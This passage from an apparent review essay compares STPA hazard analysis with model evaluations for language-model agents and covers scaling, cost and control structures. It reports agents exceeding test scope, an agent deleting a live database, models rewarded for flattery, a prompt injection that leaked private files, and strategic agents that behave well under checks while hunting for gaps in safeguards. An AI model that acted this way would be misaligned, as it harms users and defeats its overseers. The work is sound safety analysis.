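Such a comparison is feasible. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with certified engineers on 1,000 test cases from the car industry, though it used a different method of hazard analysis and covered only one type of malfunction. When given three worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 for explaining how the malfunction would become dangerous in the situation described.

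## How the cases compare, and what they found that model evaluations did not

The nine cases range from a calendar agent to a whole company. Six of the analyses come from published work. The other three, which cover the ChatGPT update, the security tests and the onboarding agents, are new applications of the method, and no outside expert has checked them.

| System | Information available | Role of the model | Change to the method | Main finding | Checked in operation? |
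|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering for military planners | A proposed design | One of several controllers | Matches unsafe control actions to published metrics | Published metrics did not cover security risks | No |
| Text-to-image service | Interviews, a workshop and public documents | Controller and controlled process | Takes losses from users' values and lists of harms | The product team adjusts the model without feedback on what the output filter catches | No, only against research and experts' views |
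| ChatGPT update | OpenAI's posts and employees' accounts | Controlled process | CAST from outside the company | Similar user ratings both trained and tested the model | Real incident, analysed afterwards |
| Calendar agent | An invented example | Controller | Skips the control diagram and adds formal rules | Three acceptable calls can add up to a leak | No, only in a formal model |
| Agents in security tests | Anthropic's reports | Controller | Treats a model's working assumptions as its process model | Models discounted evidence that networks were real | Real incidents, partly replayed by Anthropic |
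| Chat-monitoring agent | An invented example | Controlled process | Adds a table of AI-related causes | Overseers may rely on an outdated picture of the agent | No |
| Coding agent in an AI company | Several companies' public documents | Controller and controlled process | Combines STPA with STECA and FRAM | Some tasks have no named owner, and a stop can come too late | No |
| HR, IT and payroll agents | An invented example | Controllers that command one another | Adds commands between agents | Every agent can follow its instructions while a new employee goes unpaid | No |
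| Hazard-analysis tool | The tool's design and code | Controller | A program creates a slot for every possible entry | The tool needs checks in its code as well as instructions to the model | Partly, in experiments on the tool |

None of the six published analyses shows that a hazard on its list occurred in a service people were using. The two incidents did happen, but anyone who analyses them already knows the outcome. The cases are therefore weak evidence of what the method can find in advance.

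### Which steps needed work

Most of the analysts found that STPA's basic steps suited AI, but they disagreed about which step needed changes. Rismani and colleagues had to do the most work in step one, because the usual engineering lists leave out losses such as reduced creativity. They found step four "highly effective" as it was. Barrett and colleagues left step one unchanged and added their table of causes to step four.

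This may be because none of Rismani and colleagues' three cases involved an AI that might deceive its overseers, which is one of Barrett and colleagues' main concerns. Barrett and colleagues argue that STPA still suits such an AI, because engineers already use it on organisations, whose people can also be opaque and deceptive.

Carlucci and colleagues report that the methods needed little adaptation. They used standard STPA and STECA and changed only FRAM, which they suggest extending to cover functions that are neither human nor conventional technology.

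Researchers also disagree about whether earlier work can be reused. Rismani and colleagues concluded that losses and hazards depend too much on the setting to carry over from one AI system to another. Charnetzki and Pomales built six scenarios intended to carry over, but none covers late answers, which supports Rismani and colleagues' caution. A team could get some of the benefits of both approaches by writing its own list first and then checking it for gaps against the published scenarios.

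Two of the adaptations change STPA in opposite ways. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* shortens it by going almost straight from losses to requirements, while the tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* makes the model account for every kind of unsafe action. The short version can miss a hazard, such as an agent moving a meeting without permission, while the exhaustive one can contain many entries that make little sense. Nobody has compared either version with standard STPA on the same system.

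A model's role can change without any change to the software. In Rismani and colleagues' sepsis case, doctors who are free to ignore the warning system treat its alarms as information. If the hospital requires them to act on the alarms, the system constrains their decisions and becomes a controller. A test of the model's accuracy would give the same result under either policy, although a false alarm would be more dangerous when doctors must act on it.

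### What it means to miss a hazard

Carlucci and colleagues make the strongest claim for hazard analysis, that capability evaluations, alignment benchmarks and tests of a model's tendencies would not have revealed any of their findings. This is probably right, but it is almost true by definition, because the findings concern a company's staff, procedures and safeguards, while the tests examine a model. The claim does not show that the hazards are real or that only hazard analysis could find them. For example, an auditor with an organisation chart might also have noticed that nobody was responsible for pausing the model.

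Good results for one part of a system can mislead people about the whole. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives the example of a new subsystem in Boeing's 737 MAX-8. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. A company could make a similar mistake if it tested a model as a chatbot and relied on those results after giving the model tools.

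An evaluation can "miss" a hazard in three senses:

- Out of scope: nobody designed the evaluation to measure the hazard.
- Overlooked: the evaluation should have caught the hazard but did not.
- Since covered: earlier evaluations left the hazard out, but newer ones measure it.

A hazard can fit more than one description. The table sorts the main findings.

| Finding | Example | Sense in which evaluations missed it |
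|---|---|---|
| Missing responsibilities | Public documents name nobody who can pause a model | Out of scope |
| Late intervention | The safety team stops an agent after its harmful code has spread | Out of scope for model tests, though a drill could measure it |
| Unsafe combinations of tools | An agent reads a private event and then emails a colleague | Out of scope for tests of single calls, since covered in part by tests of whole tasks |
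| Misleading feedback | Users reward flattery, and the company takes their ratings as a sign of quality | Flattery: overlooked, since covered. Reliance on ratings: out of scope |
| False beliefs about the environment | A model treats a real network as a simulation | Overlooked, since covered in part |

**Missing responsibilities** are the clearest case of a hazard that model evaluations don't cover. Carlucci and colleagues found them in public documents, and Rismani and colleagues found a related problem in all three of their cases. Teams working on different parts of a system often got no feedback from each other. For example, developers may train a model on data that another group collected earlier and have no way to tell that group about problems.

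**Late intervention.** A company can time its alerts and shutdowns, and a drill might have revealed the faulty automatic shutdown that let an OpenAI research model keep running in September 2026. Other causes of delay are harder to test. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes a security team that detects an agent trying to leak company secrets but delays shutting it down because of pressure to finish important research. In a drill, managers would probably approve the shutdown quickly, since no real research would be at stake.

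**Unsafe combinations of tools.** The calendar leak was hypothetical, but *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* also cites a real demonstration involving GitHub, in which hidden instructions caused an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Testers can catch this if they follow an agent through a whole task, include private data, and check where that data ends up.

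**Misleading feedback.** Each of OpenAI's launch tests worked as designed, but none measured flattery. This was a gap in the set of tests, because OpenAI could have included one for flattery, as it later did. No test of the model, however, could reveal that the company was using similar ratings for training and for approval. Finding that required examining how the company made decisions.

**False beliefs about the environment.** Anthropic designed the security tests to measure hacking skill, not whether a model could recognise a real network. Its alignment tests should have given a stronger warning, but they barely separated the released version of Claude Mythos 5 from the safer alternative. The open internet connection was a separate fault in the practice network that only a check of the network would have found.

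### Evaluations that test more than the model

An evaluation can test more than the model alone. Charnetzki and Pomales distinguish four levels of testing for retrieval systems. The table shows how many of their six scenarios have a proposed test at each level.

| Level | What testers examine | Scenarios with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model or embedding model alone | 3 |
| Component | The retrieval part or the answer-writing part | 1 |
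| Capability | The complete retrieval system | 4 |
| System | The retrieval system together with its users | 5 |

Three of the six scenarios have tests at the system level but none at the model level: unauthorised use, errors that users cannot correct, and relying on the system too much or too little. So the gap is partly a result of where people choose to test, though these tests are only planned.

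**Agents in realistic settings.** Evaluators now often follow an agent through a complete task, as Hong, She and colleagues did with their airline, car and medical-records agents. A test of single answers could have missed rule violations that depended on earlier steps. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 real internet access, so it could observe actions that affected real people. This is more informative than a simulation, but it also exposes outsiders to the hazard the test is meant to measure.

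**Long conversations.** OpenAI now tests its models for emotional reliance, and its month-long study with MIT looked at how users were doing as well as at the chatbot's replies. A month is a long time for a company that updates its model every few weeks, so a launch test will usually have to measure warning signs, and a longer study will be needed to check whether those signs predict harm.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* starts from a proposal by Korbak and colleagues (2025) for showing that an AI company could safely use an agent it does not trust. To test the safeguards before deployment, one team designs attacks and trains substitute models. In the version the paper analyzes, the company also keeps testing its monitors and human reviewers after deployment, for example with fake attacks.

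Tests like these cover much more of the control structure than a benchmark does, but the STPA still suggests a possible gap. A reviewer who always works with the same agent might come to trust it and approve something suspicious. A fake attack could miss this if it left out the agent's usual persuasive explanations. The company could add those explanations to the test or rotate its reviewers.

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025) from Reid and colleagues. The department warns that traditional tests of single agents do not capture the risks of several agents interacting. In the paper, it links this problem to validity, which is whether an assessment measures what it claims to measure. Good scores for the HR, IT and payroll agents would be valid evidence about each agent, but not about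 whether a new employee gets paid. A simulation of the whole team could measure that directly.

These evaluations have considerably narrowed the gap for behaviour that testers can set up and observe. They help much less with problems that develop over months, such as reviewers having less and less time for each change. Detecting these problems requires the organisation's own records, with or without an STPA.

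### What hazard analysis cannot measure

STPA can identify a dangerous action but not how often it occurs. Carlucci and colleagues left their hazards unranked because estimates would have given a false impression of precision. Evaluations can estimate some of these frequencies. In the AI Security Institute's exercise, for instance, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%, but even the lower figure would justify urgent action.

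Evaluators can also measure whether a remedy works. An analyst might suggest reminding an agent which systems it may access. In Anthropic's replays, such a reminder worked far better immediately before an action than a few turns earlier. This timing effect greatly affects whether the reminder can be relied on, and a control diagram could not have shown it.

However, tests can miss rare failures, as with the onboarding agents' missed handovers, and these failures happen often when an agent is widely used. An agent that does something harmful in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 test runs without doing so, yet it would cause harm about 100 times a day if it handled 10,000 daily tasks. In STPA, analysts keep such an action on the list however rare it is. Testers can also use the analysis to choose which conditions to create, such as the slow payment system in the refund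 example.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* recommends combining hazard analysis and model evaluations in a similar way. The analysis can show where a system is safe only if the model lacks some ability, and evaluators can then test for that ability. Overseers can use the results to correct their process model of what the agent can do. Schulker's matrix of unsafe control actions and metrics was an early attempt to link the two methods.

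### The missing head-to-head comparison

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of STPA and model evaluations on the same language-model system. Three pieces of work come fairly close.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* found causes that Korbak and colleagues had not made explicit in their safety case. But the safety case was a sketch that was not meant to be exhaustive, and the one analyst who did the STPA could read it first. The paper acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

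Walsh and colleagues' wargame used separate teams of attackers and defenders, and the defenders failed to anticipate about half of the attacks. The organisers judged all but one of the attacks relevant to the system. The teams named the same four losses but ranked them differently, and the defenders missed a hazard that the attackers identified. Both teams used a version of STPA, so the wargame is not a comparison of STPA with other methods. Some of the attacks would also need practical tests to show whether they work.

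*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes a pilot at Google in which engineers used STPA to find defects in a service. They concluded that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, not a language model, and the engineers drew this conclusion after the incidents had happened.

The same paper proposes that AI companies run their own pilot. One or two people would do an STPA, compare it with the risks the company already knows about, count the new loss scenarios and assess their severity. This would be a sensible start, but counting new scenarios favours long lists, and the pilot would not show whether any of the scenarios was realistic.

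A fairer comparison could work as follows:

1. A company chooses one deployed system, such as a customer-service agent, and gives every team the same documents, access and working hours.
2. Some teams use STPA, some run evaluations, and others look for hazards across the whole organisation without STPA. Each approach has at least two teams, because analysts using the same method can reach different results.
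3. Each team writes down its findings, including the context in which each hazard would occur, and seals the list.
4. For the next year, people who have not seen the lists record incidents and near misses.
5. Judges who do not know which team wrote which finding decide whether it anticipated an incident.

The teams without STPA are essential because a good result for STPA might otherwise show only that it helps to look beyond the model, which people could do in other ways.

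Suppose there are 20 incidents. The STPA teams anticipate 12 and the evaluators anticipate 10, with six on both lists. The STPA teams therefore anticipate six that the evaluators miss, the evaluators anticipate four that the STPA teams miss, and both groups miss the remaining four. Together they anticipate 16, which is a good reason to use both methods. But if the teams without STPA anticipated the same 12 incidents as the STPA teams, there would be no evidence that STPA itself had helped.

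The judges should count a finding only if it was specific enough to suggest a remedy, because an entry like Schulker's "LLM provides non-factual response" would match almost any incident involving a wrong answer. They should also report how many findings each team submitted, since a list of 5,000 is bound to match some incidents. A finding that matches no incident may still be correct, because a serious hazard may not lead to an accident within a year.

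People should judge which principles an analysis contains, because in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* a keyword search and a language model agreed only modestly on this, with a kappa of 0.39. Teams that use language models should also repeat their runs. In the same paper, coverage of the principles once jumped to 100%, but the jump disappeared when the experiment was repeated under fixed settings.

The hardest problem is that the company should fix any serious hazard the teams find, which may prevent the incident that would have proved them right. One solution is to give the teams descriptions of systems as they were before past incidents, without telling them what went wrong. The incidents would have to be unpublished, because the analysts and their language models may already know about famous ones, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database.

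## Whether the method scales to open-ended agents

Analysts using STPA check each tool for four kinds of unsafe action, so an agent with 25 tools gives them 25 × 4 = 100 cells to fill in. Whether an action is dangerous usually depends on the circumstances. If six yes-or-no conditions matter, such as whether the user has approved the action, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations and 100 × 64 = 6,400 cells. Tools can also be dangerous in sequence, as in the calendar leak, and 25 tools form 25 × 24 = 600 ordered pairs of different tools.

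An agent that can write and run code has no finite list of actions, because it can always compose a new command. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a general-purpose web request.

In *STPD*, Harel (2026) argues that exhaustive analysis is infeasible because the number of possible states grows exponentially, and that engineers can no longer identify most hazards of adaptive systems at the design stage. The usual reply is that analysts don't have to fill in the table cells one by one. STPA starts with a few abstract actions, and analysts add detail only where they need it.

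### Starting with abstract actions

*Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) gave this reply a formal basis. The dissertation breaks the context of each unsafe control action into variables, each with a set of possible values, which makes vague entries more precise. For example, instead of saying that a robotic arm captures a spacecraft "too early", an analyst can say that it does so while the spacecraft's thrusters are on, which engineers can design against.

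Thomas's main example is an automatic train door. Four variables with two values each determine whether it is dangerous to keep the door shut, so there are 16 combinations. A table can cover them in six rows, because some values make other variables irrelevant.

| Train | Emergency | Position | Doorway | Combinations | Dangerous not to open the door? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Either | Either | Either | 8 | No |
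| Stopped | Yes | Either | Either | 4 | Yes |
| Stopped | No | At a platform | Person in the way | 1 | Yes |
| Stopped | No | At a platform | Clear | 1 | No |
| Stopped | No | Not at a platform | Person in the way | 1 | No |
| Stopped | No | Not at a platform | Clear | 1 | No |

The variables are already abstract. "Emergency" covers fire, smoke and toxic gas, because door control depends on whether passengers must get out, not on why. Engineers eventually have to replace these variables with detailed readings, and ten two-valued readings have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. But software can generate that larger table from the short one and a set of rules for how the readings determine each variable.

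Analysts could treat the agent with 25 tools in a similar way, replacing the tools with five actions: reading, changing, deleting and sending information, and spending money. That leaves 20 cells, or 1,280 with the six conditions, and many of those would merge as the train's did. The five actions also apply to an agent that writes its own code, because they describe effects rather than commands. The entry "The agent deletes data when a live service depends on them" covers the PocketOS deletion, although nobody could have predicted the exact request.

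Thomas's newer scenario method extends this approach to step four. For the deletion entry, its four classes of scenario would be:

1. The agent has correct information that a live service depends on the data, but deletes them anyway.
2. The agent's information does not show that a live service depends on the data.
3. The agent does not order a deletion, but the storage system receives an order, perhaps from another program.
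4. The storage system deletes the data without an order, perhaps because it is full.

If the storage system held every ordered deletion for 48 hours, people would have time to reverse the first three, whatever the agent's reasons. Only the fourth would need a different remedy. An open-ended agent's possible reasons are as hard to list as its actions, so finding a remedy early that works regardless of those reasons could save a lot of work.

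Thomas reports that in eight years of trials, on systems from aircraft to software, this method worked better on extremely complex systems than earlier attempts at STPA. The slides include no measurements, and Thomas is unsure whether an analysis takes longer with this method.

### What abstraction loses

An abstract variable can leave out a value that matters. Thomas points out that a door can be partly open, which is easy to miss when the listed values are "open" and "closed." In the calendar example, the user had approved the new meeting time but not the wording of the email, so an analyst who recorded approval only as yes or no might have marked the email as safe.

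The variables also have to correspond to something the controller can detect. Engineers can write a rule for using three speed sensors to tell whether a train is moving, but it is much harder to write one for using a long conversation, several files and some tool results to tell whether a database is live. Thomas notes that a controller must at least keep track of the variables that make its actions hazardous. Engineers can check this in a door controller's software, but not in a language model. The abstract table could therefore be correct even if the agent could not reliably follow it.

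Finally, one abstract action can include commands that need different safeguards. "Delete data" covers both destroying a company's records and emptying a temporary folder, which a coding agent may do many times a day. If people had to approve every deletion, they would soon click "yes" without reading. Someone therefore has to specify which deletions matter, which makes the list of actions long again.

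### What STPA cost Google

Google has published the best evidence on how much work STPA takes for large software systems. Its pilot, which found defects in a service, took two engineers five months of part-time work, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. If each worked half-time, the pilot took about five person-months.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) report in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that later analyses of some of the company's most complex systems each took only weeks of engineers' time. The engineers found hundreds of scenarios before any of them caused an outage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not report how many analyses this took or how many of the scenarios were serious.

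It illustrates the method with a 2021 outage. A Google program automatically reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. The program received incorrect data about a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it did not notify anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage. Engineers had paid a lot of attention to the quota calculation and less to the data it relied on. A 48-hour delay on an agent's deletions could fail in the same way if nobody learned that a deletion was pending.

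Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, describes difficulties that these figures leave out. Newcomers need an expert's guidance until they gain experience. Only about half of those who registered for the first three-day workshop came, and most attendees did not go on to analyse their own systems. The diagrams are small, though, typically with 10 to 15 boxes, and one with only four showed that a controller lacked information it needed.

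*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that AI companies could reduce the work involved by starting with the losses they care about most and reusing parts of one analysis in the next. They would still have to draw a detailed control structure first, so they would save work mainly in steps three and four.

Google's experience suggests that STPA can handle very large systems. But the quota program had a fixed command, and engineers could state exactly when that command was unsafe. An agent that invents its own commands is harder to analyse, even if it runs on one laptop. Google's results therefore do not settle whether STAMP's usefulness carries over to AI, a question that *Unsafe at any AUC* leaves open. One reason for doubt is that developers often specify an AI system's behaviour through examples instead of written procedures, so the method's tools may need to change.

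### New models and different analysts

Companies replace their models every few months, which could soon make an analysis out of date, but analysts do not have to start again each time. Thomas links hazards, variables and commands in a hierarchy, so engineers can trace which entries a change affects. This works well when a company gives its agent a new tool, because the tool adds an arrow to the diagram. But the diagram may stay the same when the company replaces the model, even if the new model can find access tokens that the old one did not find. Analysts therefore need to write down what they assume about the model's abilities and check those assumptions with every release.

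AI companies could do this within their safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* proposes using STPA to help choose these thresholds. For example, if a 48-hour delay on deletions protects customers only while the agent cannot switch it off, the ability to switch it off would be a sensible threshold. The analysis could also show where a company needs monitoring or emergency procedures, and incident reports could show where the analysis was wrong. The paper suggests these links but does not test them. It found that the frameworks of the time mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic way of finding hazards, and it recommends that companies disclose their method.

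Different analysts can also produce different lists. Thomas acknowledges that the formal method still relies on someone to think of the right variables. Thomas also reports in slides that the newer scenario method depends less on who does the analysis, but again gives no data. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* defends expert judgement on the grounds that data on severe AI accidents are sparse and statistics can break down for unprecedented events. This is a good answer to critics who want probabilities, but it does not help a company whose two teams disagree about what the hazards are.

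Abstraction may make such disagreements worse. Holthaus reports that choosing the right level of abstraction was a major challenge to teach in a two-day workshop. If analysts rely on abstraction to keep a large analysis manageable, the result depends on a skill that beginners find hard to learn.

A company could make use of the disagreement by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and the other finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it may have found about half of all the hazards, which would make the total

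30 / 0.5 = 60

Together the teams found 50, which leaves about ten undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently, and it will probably be too low if their training leads them to overlook the same things.

### No proof of completeness

Google slides from SREcon EMEA (2025), a conference on keeping online services running, describe STPA's output as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". Thomas, however, warns that the approach is not infallible, and the method's history supports him. Early users of STPA checked for commands that stopped too soon but not for commands that lasted too long. The second check was added in 2011, after Thomas's procedure revealed unsafe actions that earlier analyses had missed.

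Software can still prove something useful about the variables that analysts have chosen. It can check that every combination has a verdict and that the verdicts do not conflict. Let *P*(*c*) mean that giving a command in context *c* is hazardous, and *N*(*c*) that withholding it is hazardous. If

*P*(*c*) and *N*(*c*)

are both true in any context, no rule for the controller can be safe there. Suppose a coding agent finds that a hospital's booking service is leaking patients' details. Shutting the service down would stop urgent bookings, and leaving it running would leak more details. The software would flag the conflict, but people would have to resolve it. Thomas notes that the best solutions usually involve changing the design. Here, engineers might add a way to block the leak without stopping the bookings.

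None of these checks can reveal a seventh condition that nobody listed. *Unsafe at any AUC* holds that people can disprove a claim of safety but can never establish it absolutely. It also warns that a more detailed analysis increases the risk that people will take passing it as proof of safety. A table with 6,400 completed cells could easily give that impression.

### Strategic and uncontrollable agents

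Gaps in an analysis matter more if the agent is looking for them. Suppose the analysts get 64 of the 6,400 cells wrong. If an agent's mistakes were spread evenly across the cells, about one in 100 would fall into a gap. An agent trying to get around its safeguards would need to find only one gap and could then use it repeatedly.

The case for still using STPA is that an unsafe action does the same damage whatever the agent's motive. For example, a delay before the storage system deletes live data protects the data whether the agent is confused or hostile. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* also shows, in a paper exercise, that analysts can describe how an untrusted agent might defeat a company's safeguards.

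Feedback is the weaker point, because a strategic agent may behave well whenever it expects a check. Analysts could allow for this by assuming that any information the agent can influence is false, then seeing which constraints still work. The storage delay would still work if the storage system sent the notice of a pending deletion, but not if the agent wrote it.

Some agents may be impossible to control. Falzone and Treynor Sloss quote four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, have a model of it and be able to observe its state. People overseeing an agent far more capable than themselves could have a clear goal and still lack the other three. An analyst could draw an arrow labelled "stop" from the overseers to the agent even if the overseers had no power to stop it.

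STPA can help identify which condition is missing. If no redesign can supply it, it is sensible not to deploy the agent. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* acknowledges that some high-stakes settings may require agents with very limited autonomy, or no agents at all. This advice is useful before launch but much less useful once an agent is running and nobody can withdraw it.

### Narrower agents and run-time constraints

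One response is to build agents that do less. The calendar agent has three tools, so it has 12 cells and only six ordered pairs of tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* argues that narrow agents are easier to secure because developers can state precisely what they must not do, and that they are still valuable for routine company work such as rescheduling meetings.

Many people want agents for work they cannot specify in advance, so restricting agents to narrow tasks will not suit them. The PocketOS deletion also showed that an agent with a narrow task can still have broad powers, so the restriction has to cover what the agent can reach as well as what it has been asked to do. Companies that divide a broad job among several narrow agents also have to analyse how those agents interact, as the onboarding example showed. Where the job allows it, though, narrowing the agent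 is probably the most dependable response available, because it removes hazards instead of requiring someone to predict them.

A second response is to enforce constraints while the agent runs. If a constraint protects the data itself, analysts don't have to list every command that might delete it. Enforcement works well for deletions and payments, which pass through a system that can refuse or delay them. It works less well for bad advice, because no program can reliably recognise every harmful sentence.

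Harel would go further and have the system check at run time whether its designers' assumptions still hold. One example is a 2001 friendly-fire accident near Kandahar, in which replacing a GPS unit's battery reset the stored position from the target's to the unit's own. Harel attributes the accident to a design that let the device's mode differ from what the mission required, not to a malfunction. Under Harel's proposal, a system that cannot confidently identify its situation switches to a safe mode that allows only cautious actions.

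An open-ended agent constantly meets unfamiliar situations, so it might spend much of its time in safe mode. Harel also concedes that the extra mechanisms make the analysis considerably more complex. Safety researchers have long disagreed about whether additional controls reduce risk or add to it by complicating systems. *Unsafe at any AUC* follows Leveson in arguing that a control can help if engineers derive it from a model of the whole system and keep checking it against the model. Google's unannounced quota reduction shows what can happen when a safeguard lacks part of its control loop.

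### Updating and drafting the analysis

Companies can also revise an analysis when one of its assumptions fails. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* recommends recording how each safeguard connects to the scenarios, hazards and losses it addresses, so that people can find the affected parts of the analysis after an incident. Companies also need a way to notice that an assumption has failed, and the table gives examples for a coding agent.

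| Assumption | Sign that it has failed | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can delete data only through the storage tool | The storage log shows a deletion with no matching tool call | Entries about deletion |
| The agent stops when it lacks permission | The agent finishes a task with a credential that nobody gave it | Entries that rely on permissions |
| Reviewers have time to read every change | The average review takes less than two minutes | Entries that rely on human review |

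Updating the analysis works best when the first sign of a problem is a near miss. If the harm is irreversible, the first sign may be the accident itself, so a company would also need to test the analysis's assumptions each time it changed the model.

Language models could make all this cheaper by drafting the analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that STPA suits them because it divides the work into small, linked tasks that people can check. But the checking takes time too. If an engineer spent two minutes on each of 6,400 entries, the review would take

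6,400 × 2 / 60 ≈ 213 hours

or more than five working weeks, and much of it might need repeating when the next model arrived. The hazard-analysis tool that examined itself also showed that a model can fill every slot without producing a sensible analysis.

Thomas found major obstacles to full automation, especially when engineers have no complete model of the system and its surroundings, as is normally the case with an open-ended agent. Thomas suggests instead that engineers write general rules and ordinary software applies them to the table. For example, the rule "deleting data is hazardous whenever a live service depends on them" settles 32 of the 64 combinations for that command. The software fills in those rows, then shows where rules conflict and which rows no rule covers. Thomas reports that a few rules have been enough to complete tables with hundreds of rows. A language model could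 propose the rules, so that engineers review perhaps a few dozen rules instead of thousands of cells. Engineers would still have to think of the conditions that the rules leave out.
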